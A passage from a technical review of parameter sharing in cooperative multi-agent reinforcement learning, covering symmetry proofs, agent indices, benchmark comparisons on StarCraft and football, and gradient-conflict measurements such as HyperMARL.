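Kuba and colleagues also looked for this loss in simulated robots. They trained their algorithm with and without sharing on two tasks, one with 2 agents and one with 6. Sharing led to worse final policies, and the gap was larger with 6 agents, as they expected from their proof. This only weakly supports the proof. Each agent controlled a different part of a robot's body, so sharing may have done worse simply because the parts have different jobs.

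The reward function determines whether a team loses reward when its agents behave identically. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) studies teams in which each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One function combines the agents' efforts on a task into a score, and another combines the task scores into the team's reward. Suppose there are two agents and two tasks, each task's score is the highest effort any agent puts into it, and the reward is the lower of the two scores. Two agents that each specialize in a different task earn 1, while two agents that divide their effort identically earn at most 0.5, by splitting it evenly. If the score is instead the lowest effort and the reward is the higher score, the agents do best by both putting all their effort into the same task, so identical behavior earns the full 1.

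### Why changing one agent does not help

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study the same problem with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers. The team earns 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they serve the same group. The best shared policy is again a coin toss, which earns 1.5 on average.

The coin toss is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve the result by changing its own behavior alone. If one taxi tosses a coin, the other will meet it half the time whatever the other does. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that, in any game where all agents receive the same payoff, a shared policy is a Nash equilibrium if the agents cannot improve the result by all making the same small change to it.

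The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one agent could gain by switching to some action. Now let all n agents move a tiny probability δ to that action. The chance that this changes exactly one agent's action is roughly proportional to δ, while the chance that it changes two or more is proportional to δ². For a small enough δ, the gain from single changes outweighs any harm from the rest, so the shared change would improve the return, which contradicts the starting assumption.

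If a shared policy is trained to such an optimum and the agents are then separated, updating only one agent cannot raise the return, and at least two must change together. In the XOR game, changing one agent's probability of choosing a given action from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the expected return at 0.5, but moving one agent to 0.6 and the other to 0.4 raises it to 0.52. Emmons and colleagues show that, except in certain degenerate games, a shared optimum must be deterministic to remain a local optimum when the agents are free to differ.

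One experiment measured how often random choice matters in small games, using 100 generated games for each combination of 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions. When payoffs were random, the best shared policy found in the experiment randomized between actions in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size. It never did so in games where payoffs were highest when all players chose the same action. The random games are not a sample of real tasks, so these percentages show only that the problem is not rare.

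The best shared policy can also fall only slightly short of the optimum. In another example by Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose a, b or c. They earn 1 if all choose a, slightly more (1 + ε) if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c, and 0 otherwise. A shared policy that aims for the higher reward should choose b a tenth of the time and c otherwise, but this produces the right combination only 39% of the time. Always choosing a is better, and falls short of the optimum by only ε.

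### Homogeneous Markov games

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, looked for a class of tasks in which sharing loses nothing. A Markov game is a multi-agent task in which the next state and the rewards depend only on the current state and the agents' actions. Chen and colleagues assume that every agent can see the full state, and call a Markov game homogeneous if it meets three conditions:

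- All agents have the same available actions. The state also splits into one local state per agent, and every agent has the same possible local states.
- If agents trade places, taking over each other's local states and actions, their rewards trade places too, and the game unfolds with the same probabilities.
- Each agent sees the state from its own point of view without losing information. If two agents trade local states, they also trade observations.

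Their example is cooperative navigation, in which N agents move around a plane and try to cover N landmarks without colliding. An agent's local state contains its own position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks. Its actions change its velocity, and the same physics applies to every agent, so swapping agents does not change the dynamics. Each agent observes its own position and velocity, and the positions of landmarks and teammates relative to itself.

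A shared policy can work here because each agent observes positions relative to its own. Suppose agent 1 is at position 0 on a line, agent 2 is at position 4, and the landmarks are at 1 and 5. If both agents received the same list of positions, labelled by agent number, a shared policy would give them the same action distribution. With relative positions, agent 1 sees its teammate 4 units ahead and the landmarks 1 and 5 units ahead, while agent 2 sees its teammate 4 units behind, one landmark 3 units behind and the other 1 unit ahead. The rule "go to the nearest landmark" then sends agent 1 to position 1 and agent 2 to position 5.

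Chen and colleagues proved that in a homogeneous Markov game, the best shared policy achieves as high a return as the best set of separate policies. Their examples include drones that monitor an area and StarCraft battles in which all of a team's units are the same type. Teams that mix unit types don't qualify. *E(3)-Equivariant Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later treated these games as one case of a wider class of symmetric games.

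### Agents in the same situation

The XOR game appears to contradict this theorem. As a Markov game, it has a single state, in which both agents have the same local state, "ready". All three conditions hold. The agents have the same actions and the same possible local states. The reward does not change if they trade places. Each agent observes "ready", which identifies the full state, and trading local states swaps two identical observations. Yet the best shared policy earns 0.5, while the best separate policies earn 1.

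The proof in Chen and colleagues' appendix has a gap. They take any state s and any two agents i and j, and form a second state s′ by swapping the two agents' local states. They then claim that, because the game is symmetric, some optimal joint policy has agent i do in s what agent j does in s′. Agent i in s has the same observation as agent j in s′, so the claim implies that agents with the same observation behave alike, which a shared policy requires.

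If the two local states differ, s and s′ are different states, and an optimal policy for one can be copied to the other with the roles swapped. If the local states are equal, s′ is the same state as s, and the claim amounts to assuming that some optimal policy has both agents behave alike in s. Symmetry does not guarantee this, only that if "agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B" is optimal, the reverse is optimal too. The example that illustrates the proof has three agents in three different positions, so it does not cover equal local states.

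Some shared policy is optimal if no two agents ever have the same local state. Because the game is symmetric, an optimal joint action for one state remains optimal when the agents swap both their local states and their actions. Choosing actions this way makes each agent's action depend on its situation and not on its index. If two agents have the same local state, the argument still works, but only if some optimal joint action gives them both the same action.

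The observation condition also needs fixing when there are three or more agents. It requires agent 1's observation to stay the same when agents 2 and 3 swap local states, which conflicts with its requirement that agent 1 be able to work out the exact state, including which teammate is where. The natural fix is to let observations leave out which teammate is which. Homogeneous agents lose nothing useful by this as long as no two of them tie.

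Ties are not a serious problem in cooperative navigation, where agents move in continuous space and will almost never have exactly the same position and velocity. Near-ties may still be difficult, because two agents with nearly the same position and velocity give the network nearly the same inputs, and it must output opposite decisions. Exact ties are more likely on a grid or among software agents. Emmons and colleagues note that two real machines cannot occupy the same place, but expect that customer service chatbots or nodes in a computer cluster may well have identical initial conditions.

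The theorem also assumes that agents can see everything. If they see only their surroundings, two agents in different places can receive the same observation, such as an empty stretch of floor, even if one should turn left and the other right.

Chen and colleagues use the game by Kuba and colleagues as an example of a non-homogeneous game, but they restate it with one winning combination instead of two. Under the restated rules, the best return from a shared policy would be 1/2ⁿ, half the figure they quote. They say that the game fails the observation condition because each agent observes the raw state, but the raw state satisfies that condition when there is a single state in which all local states are equal. With four or more agents, the original game is not homogeneous because its reward changes when certain agents trade places. The two-agent version meets every condition, so it is a counterexample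 to the theorem.

A game can be symmetric even when its best policies are not. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) defines the two properties separately. Two agents are of the same type if some relabelling of agents, states, actions and observations maps one agent to the other, and relabelling any joint policy in this way relabels the expected returns to match. A policy is symmetric only if relabelling leaves it unchanged. In the XOR game both agents are of the same type, but the policy "agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B" is not symmetric. The paper leaves out shared random signals, which could change which agents count as the same type because they would let agents coordinate in ways that independent choices cannot.

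One of their examples shows that agents of different types can share a policy without losing reward. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team's reward equals agent 1's choice. The agents are not interchangeable, because only agent 1 affects the reward, but a shared policy that always chooses 1 is optimal. Whether agents are identical therefore doesn't determine whether sharing lowers the reward. That depends on whether some optimal plan lets agents with the same inputs act the same way.

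### Adding an agent index

An agent index removes ties by giving agents different inputs. The proof by Terry and colleagues that one policy with an index can represent any set of individual policies takes three steps:

1. Suppose first that no observation could ever reach two different agents. Then anyone who sees an observation can tell which agent received it. Define a single policy that looks up the agent and does whatever that agent's own policy would do. From each agent's point of view, this policy is identical to its own.
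2. Now suppose that agents can receive the same observation o. Attach the agent's number, so that agent 1 receives (o, 1) and agent 2 receives (o, 2). No two agents can receive the same pair, and the rules of the game have not changed.
3. Apply the first step to the new observations. Since the single policy can copy any set of individual policies, it can copy an optimal set.

In the XOR game, the single policy chooses A on input 1 and B on input 2, and earns a reward of 1. In the game by Kuba and colleagues, it can choose 0 for the first half of the agents and 1 for the second half, however many there are. This works even if the agents aren't homogeneous, because the policy can give each input number an entirely different behavior.

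The proof treats a policy as a lookup table of unlimited size, and a small neural network may be unable to represent every such table. Suppose that each of two agents sees a bit, and agent 1 should copy it while agent 2 should output the opposite. A shared network with no hidden layer cannot represent both behaviors, because the agent index only adds a constant to each action's score, while the bit must have opposite effects for the two agents. Adding a hidden layer makes this possible. Fu and colleagues point out that a large enough network can in principle represent agent-specific policies with either separate weights or an agent index, but that separate weights give each agent more control.

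Another way to give agents different inputs is to let them act in turn. Fu and colleagues trained auto-regressive policies, in which each agent sees the actions of those before it. In the XOR game, the second agent can choose whichever action the first did not. This method can also learn all of the optimal plans. In the four-agent permutation game, 24 of the 256 joint actions win, and the auto-regressive policy learned to play all 24, while separate policies always converged on one. But agents have to communicate their actions as they act, which ordinary decentralised execution doesn't allow.

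### Breaking symmetry with memory

Agents can also find different roles without an index if they play more than once and remember what happened. Suppose two agents with a shared policy play the XOR game for many rounds, and each remembers its own last action and whether the team won. They can both follow this rule:

- Until the team wins, choose A or B with equal probability.
- After the first win, keep choosing the action that won.

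The agents must choose different actions to get their first win, so from then on one always plays A and the other always plays B. Both follow the same rule, but they behave differently because their memories differ.

Until the first win, each round succeeds with probability 1/2, so the team loses round t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. Over T rounds, it loses 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2⁻ᵀ = 1 − 2⁻ᵀ rounds on average, and its expected return is T − 1 + 2⁻ᵀ. With ten rounds that is about 9, compared with 5 for agents that toss coins in every round and 10 for agents that start with fixed roles. No shared policy without an agent index can do better, because until the first win the agents have seen and done the same things, so each attempt succeeds at most half the time.

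The agents need randomness to take different roles and memory of their own choices to keep them. Copies of a network that always take the highest-valued action keep choosing alike, however much they remember. Feeding each agent its own last action, as Foerster and colleagues did in their 2016 riddles, gives it a memory of its choices.

The loss grows quickly with team size if agents observe only whether the whole team succeeded. In the game by Kuba and colleagues, eight agents that choose at random need 128 rounds on average to win for the first time, a search they could avoid entirely if each had an index.

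Game theorists study similar rules for players who must coordinate without talking. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) defines a protocol as a rule that turns the history of play into probabilities for the next choice, and compares the simplest two-choice game to a "pavement tango", in which two pedestrians keep stepping into each other's way. In the "wait-or-move" protocol from *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games* (2020), each player responds to a failure by choosing one of two options with probability 1/2 each. As with the rule for the repeated XOR game, this randomness can lead two players in identical positions to act differently.

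Once identical agents have taken different roles, their positions can sometimes keep them in those roles without any memory. In the Bridge game, two agents start at opposite corners and must cross a bridge that fits only one at a time, so one has to step aside. Fu and colleagues trained each method on this game three times and measured the average reward, which penalizes time spent away from the goal. Separate networks and a shared network with an agent index both reached the best possible score, −0.48. A shared network without an index scored −0.64, and two value decomposition methods scored −1.18 and −1.48. The shared network without an index did about as well as one would expect if its agents hesitated at random until one gave way, after which their positions kept them in different roles. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

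### What the proofs leave out about learning

All of these proofs concern what a policy can represent. A shared policy without an index cannot exceed the 0.5 limit in the one-round XOR game, however much experience it trains on. The positive results guarantee only that a good shared policy exists. Terry and colleagues say their theorem shows that an index "allows for convergence to optimal policies", but their proof constructs the policy directly and involves no learning algorithm. Training with an index may still fail to find that policy, for instance because the agents' gradients conflict.

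Chen and colleagues come closer to a result about learning by proving that if agents keep averaging their policy weights, training eventually settles on a common policy. The proof assumes that the critic is linear and that agents see everything, and the common policy may be only a local optimum. They write that the speed of convergence is an open problem. In a toy game, averaging policy weights made learning slightly faster. In larger tests, it always helped when agents communicated sparingly but sometimes hurt when they communicated fully. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because more similar agents explore less.

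Terry and colleagues proved that a shared network with an agent index can represent the same policies as separate networks, but the two can still learn differently. When Fu and colleagues trained both in StarCraft, the shared network won more often on most maps, especially those with many agents.

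## Benchmark comparisons of shared and separate networks

Researchers test whether shared or separate networks learn better by training the same algorithm with each and comparing scores on a standard set of tasks, called a benchmark. The best-known comparisons, from 2017 to 2022, mostly favor sharing. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed.

### Two-player mazes in 2017

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) introduced VDN, a method that estimates the team's Q-value as the sum of one Q-value per agent. The researchers then added weight sharing and an agent index, which they call role information, and tested the variants on seven two-player maze tasks, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes each.

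Sharing helped most in the hardest version of the game Fetch, in which two agents collect items from the far side of a map and carry them home. The team earns 3 points per pickup and 5 per delivery, so it does best if one agent sets out while the other returns. When the map had only one narrow corridor, teams with separate networks had what Sunehag and colleagues call the "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, its partner's exploration interferes and lowers the team's score, so the partner learns to do little. With shared weights, the partner runs the same improving policy. A team with both sharing and an agent index learned this task perfectly. This combination also beat sharing alone in Switch, where two agents must pass each other in a corridor and coordinate more easily if they are not identical.

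Parameter sharing caused problems in Checkers, where agents collect apples and avoid lemons. An apple is worth 10 points if the first agent eats it and 1 if the second does, so a single network has to produce values on two very different scales. These agents are not identical, so this result is not evidence against sharing among identical agents.

### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, ran a much broader comparison. Their 25 tasks fall into five families:

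- **Matrix games.** Two agents each pick one of three actions, 25 times in a row, and a payoff table sets the team's reward.
- **Particle environment.** Two or three agents move around a plane to cover landmarks, chase prey or guide each other.
- **StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge.** Each agent controls one unit in a battle against the video game's built-in AI.
- **Level-based foraging.** Agents on a grid collect food, and some items need several agents at once.
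- **Multi-robot warehouse.** Robots fetch requested shelves, see only the squares next to them, and earn a reward only when they deliver.

Papoudakis and colleagues ran each algorithm five times per task. Their main score is the highest average return the algorithm reached at any point in training. They gave shared networks an agent index, and they tuned settings such as the learning rate separately for shared and separate networks, which many comparisons don't do.

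Averaged over the nine algorithms, sharing raised returns in every family except the matrix games. Papoudakis and colleagues write that these average differences do not look statistically significant, but that several individual results do. One of their strongest algorithms was MAPPO, a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a policy directly while limiting how far each update can change it. MAPPO adds a critic that sees the whole state during training.

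| Task (MAPPO) | Shared with index | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, tiny, 2 robots | 21.2 ± 1.5 | 17.5 ± 4.5 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 4 robots | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 38.7 ± 3.0 |
| Warehouse, small, 4 robots | 27.0 ± 1.8 | 13.8 ± 1.6 |
| Foraging, 8 × 8 grid, 2 agents, 2 items | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, 3 agents, 5 items | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 0.49 ± 0.19 |
| Speaker-Listener | −10.7 ± 0.3 | −14.4 ± 3.6 |
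| Penalty game (penalty of 25) | 50 ± 0 | 90 ± 80 |

Sharing helped most where rewards were rare. The "small" warehouse has nearly twice the floor area of the "tiny" one, so robots complete a delivery by chance less often. Sharing almost doubled MAPPO's return there, and added 28% in the tiny warehouse with the same number of robots. This fits Papoudakis and colleagues' explanation that a shared network trains on more trajectories. But five of the nine algorithms, including VDN, failed to learn the task with or without sharing, and their robots delivered fewer than 1.5 shelves per episode in every warehouse.

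Speaker-Listener is one of the particle tasks in which Papoudakis and colleagues see the clearest improvement from sharing. One agent knows which of three landmarks is the goal but cannot move, so it has to signal the goal to a partner that can. Six of the nine algorithms scored better with sharing, though two of them improved only by a tiny margin. MAPPO's results also varied far more from run to run with separate networks. The two agents have different observations, actions and jobs, so the researchers padded the shorter input with zeros and blocked invalid actions to let one network serve both. The result is therefore evidence that a network with an index can handle unlike agents, but weak evidence about identical ones. The chase task, in which three identical predators hunt one prey, is more relevant, and seven of the nine algorithms did better with sharing there.

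The penalty game shows why the matrix games were an exception. It is like the XOR game, but with a penalty for matching and a safe option. The team earns 10 if one agent picks the first action and the other picks the third, but loses points if both pick the first or both pick the third. If both pick the second, they earn 2. Over 25 rounds, the best plan earns 250 and the safe one earns 50. With a penalty of 25, every team with a shared network learned the safe plan. The five teams with separate networks averaged 90, which is what one team at 250 and four at 50 would produce. By the same arithmetic, a related algorithm, MAA2C, found the best plan in two of its five runs without sharing and in none with it. These successes are very few, and at harsher penalties both algorithms scored 50 with or without sharing.

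The foraging results in the per-task tables contain errors. On a 10 × 10 grid with three agents and three items, VDN with separate networks has a highest return of 0.39 but an average return over training of 0.80. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The shared version's highest return was 0.84, so sharing either more than doubled the highest return or barely changed it, depending on which figure is wrong. The figures for QMIX, another value decomposition method, and for independent Q-learning have the same problem on this task, but MAPPO's do not.

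### StarCraft maps with and without an index

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, shared parameters in every task with homogeneous agents, meaning agents with the same observation and action spaces. They used separate networks only for a version of Speaker-Listener, the task in which Papoudakis and colleagues saw a clear gain from sharing. To support their use of sharing, Yu, Velu and colleagues compared MAPPO with shared and separate networks on ten StarCraft maps.

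Fu and colleagues later added a shared network without an index to the comparison. Their figures for the other two arrangements are the same as Yu and colleagues', so the two papers are not independent evidence. Together they compare all three arrangements, which the 2016 communication experiments did not do. The table shows the median percentage of battles won over six runs.

| Map | Shared with index | Shared without index | Separate |
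|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100.0 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| 2s3z | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 100.0 | 96.7 | 93.8 |
| 3s5z | 96.9 | 95.2 | 80.4 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 96.9 | 86.5 | 78.4 |
| corridor | 100.0 | 92.6 | 82.2 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 42.3 | 37.8 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 35.3 | 44.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 79.9 | 11.4 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 13.0 |

Most map names count the units on each side. In 5m_vs_6m, for example, five marines face six, and in 6h_vs_8z, six hydralisks face eight zealots. All three arrangements win nearly every battle on easy maps, but separate networks win far fewer than the other two on the hardest maps.

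The benefits of sharing and of adding an agent index vary by map. On 6h_vs_8z and MMM2, a shared network without an index wins about 80% and 92% of battles, so the advantage over separate networks comes almost entirely from sharing. On 5m_vs_6m, sharing without an index does slightly worse than separate networks, but adding the index raises the win rate from 35% to 89%. The five marines on that map are the same type of unit, so even homogeneous agents can gain a lot from an index.

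Fu and colleagues report that separate networks fall behind mainly on maps with many agents, and they attribute this to model size. The table supports this only weakly. Separate networks win 99% of battles on 1c3s5z, which has nine units, but only 44% on 5m_vs_6m, which has five marines. The difficulty of the battle seems to matter more than the number of agents.

### Football

Separate networks did better in football. Fu and colleagues also tested six short scenarios from Google Research Football, a simulator in which a few agents try to score against scripted opponents. The last column of the table below gives Yu and colleagues' results with a shared MAPPO network in the same scenarios. All figures are success rates in percent, but Fu and colleagues report medians over six runs, and Yu and colleagues report averages.

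| Scenario | Shared with index | Separate | Shared, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 90.7 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| Counterattack, easy | 79.5 | 92.4 | 87.8 |
| Counterattack, hard | 68.2 | 67.8 | 77.4 |
| Corner | 27.3 | 21.6 | 65.5 |
| Pass and shoot | 43.4 | 53.3 | 94.9 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 66.6 | 78.8 | 76.8 |

In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, separate networks did better than shared ones by 10 to 13 points in three scenarios, about the same in two, and worse by about 6 points in the corner scenario. The gains make sense if attackers benefit from taking up different positions. Fu and colleagues recommend always giving the policy some information about which agent it is acting for, and trying separate networks when the team is small.

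The results in the last column weaken the case for separate networks. In the pass-and-shoot scenario, Yu and colleagues' shared network succeeded 95% of the time, while Fu and colleagues' shared network succeeded 43% of the time and their separate networks 53%. The two shared networks should be similar, because Fu and colleagues built on Yu and colleagues' code, but the gap between them is about five times the gap between Fu and colleagues' shared and separate networks. Differences in settings or training length probably explain much of the larger gap.

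StarCraft results vary in a similar way. On the corridor map, Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO won 100% of battles with a shared network and 82% with separate networks. Papoudakis and colleagues found that it won 68% and about 1%. The advantage of sharing was therefore 18 points in one paper and about 67 in the other. The papers score runs differently, but that cannot account for a difference this large.

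### Why these comparisons are hard to read

The comparison is uneven because the shared network trains on more samples. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) describes sharing as multiplying the training batch by the number of matching agents, and lists shorter and more stable training as the benefits. Yu and colleagues note that their batches grow with the team for this reason. They also found that MAPPO usually has a critical batch size, below which its final performance is poor. With separate networks for a team of six, each network trains on a sixth of the samples and may fall below that size. The separate networks may therefore have failed on 6h_vs_8z because each update used too little data, not because six sets of weights are worse than one.

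When six agents share one network, it trains on six times as many samples per environment step as each separate network would. Whether this makes a comparison at equal steps unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the main concern is simulator time, both teams should get the same number of steps, because the extra samples are the benefit of sharing. If the aim is to find out whether one network can perform as well as six, the separate networks should get six times as many steps or train on each other's experience.

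The choice of hyperparameters can also favor sharing. Yu and colleagues tuned their algorithms with sharing in every task but one, and they don't describe tuning the separate networks in their StarCraft ablation. If those networks used hyperparameters that suit a shared network, part of their deficit comes from poor tuning. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned both shared and separate networks, but on only one task per family. For StarCraft they used the map 3s5z, where MAPPO won 96% of battles with sharing and 94% without. On MMM2, a map they did not tune on, it won 73% with sharing and none without. The separate networks may have been more sensitive to the change of map.

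Tuning shared and separate networks separately can make their scores harder to compare, because the chosen settings can differ in other ways. For IPPO, a PPO variant whose critic sees only one agent's observations, tuning for foraging tasks led to a plain network when agents shared parameters and a recurrent one when they did not. The difference in score therefore reflects network type as well as sharing.

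Separate networks also have more weights in total, which may help the agents specialise but leaves more to learn from less data.

The popular benchmarks rarely test specialisation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents in the vast majority of their environments are homogeneous. Kim and colleagues describe the best strategies in foraging and in a newer StarCraft benchmark as largely uniform, with agents heading for the nearest food together or all firing at the nearest enemy. A method that makes agents behave alike will score well on such tasks.

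### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers more often include the baselines needed to separate these effects. For example, *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes three: no sharing, full sharing, and full sharing with an agent index.

In tests that Kim and colleagues published in February 2026, a fully shared network outperformed separate ones in level-based foraging and SMACv2, the newer StarCraft benchmark, repeating the older pattern for agents with similar jobs. They credit the shared network's more efficient use of samples. Separate networks did better in multi-agent MuJoCo, a simulator that divides one robot's body among several agents, so that one might control the front legs and another the hind legs.

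That reversal is not surprising. Every agent in these robot tasks receives the same observation of the whole body, so a shared network without an agent index cannot reliably assign them different jobs. The result shows that this kind of robot needs agents that can behave differently, but not that identical agents in different places should have separate networks.

To control for parameter count, Kim and colleagues also widened or narrowed each method's network until it had as many parameters as the separate networks combined, or half as many. They concluded that their own method, which shares only part of the network, stayed competitive at both sizes.

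Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) present a larger challenge to sharing in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained MAPPO and two other algorithms on 18 tasks modeled on real robot hands, swarms of quadrotor drones, traffic signals and power grids. They changed one setting at a time, including whether agents shared parameters, and trained each version five times. They measured cooperation under normal conditions, robustness (performance during disturbances to the agents' observations, actions or environment) and resilience (recovery after the disturbance ends).

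Sharing often lowered all three. Li and colleagues give two reasons. Sharing makes it harder for agents to learn features specific to their own position, and it leads every agent to rely on the same policy, so the team is more vulnerable when a disturbance affects some of its members.

The researchers report p < 0.001 from a paired test, but this probably overstates the certainty. The test appears to use 162 pairs, one for each combination of 18 tasks, three algorithms and three measures. The three measures for a task come from the same trained agents, so they are not independent evidence. Because the researchers changed one setting at a time, they also did not retune the others for each arrangement, which could have disadvantaged either one.

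The word "homogeneous" can be misleading when applied to the traffic tasks. Li and colleagues chose tasks in which all agents have the same kinds of observations and actions, but they attribute the poor results to differences between junctions, which need distinct strategies. Two traffic lights can have the same input and output formats while one stands on a main road and the other on a side street. These agents are not identical under the definition of homogeneity that requires the same role in the rules, so theory gives no reason to expect that they can share parameters without losing performance.

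Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison on older benchmarks and found that sharing improved results in StarCraft but not in the particle environment or multi-agent MuJoCo. Papoudakis and colleagues, however, saw gains in both StarCraft and the particle environment. The StarCraft advantage is therefore the best-replicated result for sharing, and it may not hold in other tasks.

In a further analysis of how settings interact, Li and colleagues found that parameter sharing benefited homogeneous agents (p < 0.05). They recommend turning it on for homogeneous teams and off for heterogeneous ones.

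## Measurements of interference between agents in a shared network

Benchmark scores show where parameter sharing helps or hurts, but not why. The usual explanation for the harm is gradient conflict, in which different agents' gradients push a shared weight in opposite directions. Since 2021, several groups have measured this conflict inside networks or developed remedies for it. Other researchers have traced failures of shared networks to how agents change during training.

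### When two agents push the same weight

Suppose agent 1 would earn more reward if a shared weight were larger, and its update would raise the weight by 0.8. Agent 2 would earn more if the weight were smaller, and its update would lower it by 0.7. Averaging the two updates raises the weight by only (0.8 − 0.7)/2 = 0.05, while either update alone would move it at least 14 times as far.

A network has thousands of weights, so researchers compare whole gradients using cosine similarity. They multiply the two agents' gradients weight by weight, add up the products and divide by the product of the gradients' lengths. The result is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a network has two weights. The agents push the first in opposite directions, agent 1 by 0.8 and agent 2 by 0.7, and both push the second up, by 0.3 and 0.4. The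 cosine is (−0.56 + 0.12)/(0.85 × 0.81), or about −0.64. The agents conflict overall, but averaging their gradients still raises the second weight by 0.35.

Gradients at right angles cause a milder problem than conflicting gradients. Each learner still improves with every step, but more slowly, whereas under conflict a step can make one learner worse. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which studies the phases of a task rather than different agents, calls this problem gradient dilution. The average of M equally long gradients at right angles to each other is 1/√M as long as each one, or a quarter as long for 16. In that study, the measured alignment fell at close to this rate, which pointed to dilution.

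The average cosine between pairs of agents' gradients becomes harder to interpret as teams grow. If n gradients of equal length cancel completely, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two agents, −0.33 for four and −0.07 for sixteen. A value near zero can therefore mean total cancellation in a large team but harmless dilution in a small one.

### Mixing the agent index with the observation

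In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) measured conflict in a game that should be easy for a shared network with an agent index. Each of n agents chooses one of n actions, and if k agents choose the same action, each earns 1/k. Those k agents earn 1 in total, so the team's average reward is the number of different actions chosen divided by n. An episode lasts ten rounds, and every agent sees the whole team's choices from the previous round. The team does best if agent 1 always plays action 1, agent 2 action 2, and so on, which requires only the index.

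The researchers trained each arrangement ten times. The last column below is the expected reward of agents that choose at random, 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

| Agents | Separate | Shared without index | Shared with index | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

Without an index, the shared network scored 1/n, so all its agents chose the same action. Adding the index helped only a little. With 16 agents, the reward was 0.13, which means the team used about two different actions out of a possible 16.

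With 16 agents, separate networks scored no better than random choice (the random column), so they had hardly learned to divide up the actions. They beat the shared network mainly because they start out different from one another. The shared network with an index did worse than random choice at every team size because its agents never became different enough.

In the opposite game, where agents earn the most by all choosing the same action, the shared network without an index scored a perfect 1.00 at every team size. With an index, it scored 0.91 for two agents and 0.55 for sixteen. Separate networks scored 0.83 for two agents and 0.07 for sixteen.

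To find out why the index worked so poorly, Tessera and colleagues removed the observation and gave the shared network only the index. The network then scored higher in the specialisation game at every team size. The cosine between agents' gradients was negative when the network received both inputs and close to zero when it received only the index. They conclude that conflict arises when an observation and an index pass through the same weights, because two agents with similar observations need different actions. A one-round version of the game, in which agents have nothing to observe, fits this view: the shared network with an index stayed close to the best possible score in teams of up to 32.

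That comparison is confounded. The best plan ignores the observation, so removing the observation also removes a distraction, and the network might have improved for that reason even if conflict had done no harm.

### Generating each agent's weights from its index

Tessera and colleagues propose HyperMARL, which processes each agent's index separately from its observation. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, takes the index and produces the agent's policy weights. The policy then takes only the observation as input.

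The update to the hypernetwork is a sum over agents, where each agent's term is the product of two factors. The first describes how the agent's weights respond to changes in the hypernetwork, and it depends only on the agent's index. The second is the ordinary policy gradient for the agent's weights, averaged over its own experience. Because the agents share the hypernetwork's weights, their updates can still conflict, but they conflicted less than the updates of agents that used a shared network with an index.

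The simplest version of the hypernetwork has one row of weights for each agent, plus a row that all agents share. Without the shared row, it would be the same as separate networks, so it is not surprising that it succeeds on tasks where separate networks do well. The version with hidden layers is a better test because its agents share much more. It starts from a learned list of numbers for each agent, called an embedding.

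Tessera and colleagues tested HyperMARL on 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents. In Dispersion, where four agents must each collect a different piece of food, separate networks learned the best policy, while ordinary shared networks did poorly even with longer training. Both versions of HyperMARL matched the separate networks, and their agents differed from one another about as much as agents with separate networks did. In a simulated humanoid whose body is divided among 17 agents, HyperMARL was the only method with a shared actor that learned stably. On StarCraft-like maps where agents benefit from acting alike, its final performance was about the same as that of ordinary sharing.

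The embeddings also changed with the task. In a navigation task where four agents headed for the same goal, the average cosine distance between embeddings fell from its starting value of 1.0 to 0.88. When each agent had its own goal, the distance was 1.01. The hypernetwork thus treated agents more alike when they shared a goal, though the shift was small.

Tessera and colleagues ran two controls to test why HyperMARL works. They widened the ordinary shared networks to give them as many trainable weights as HyperMARL, and those networks still did worse in Dispersion. They also fed the observation into the hypernetwork alongside the agent index, which lowered scores in both Dispersion and the humanoid task. This is the most direct evidence that mixing the two inputs does harm.

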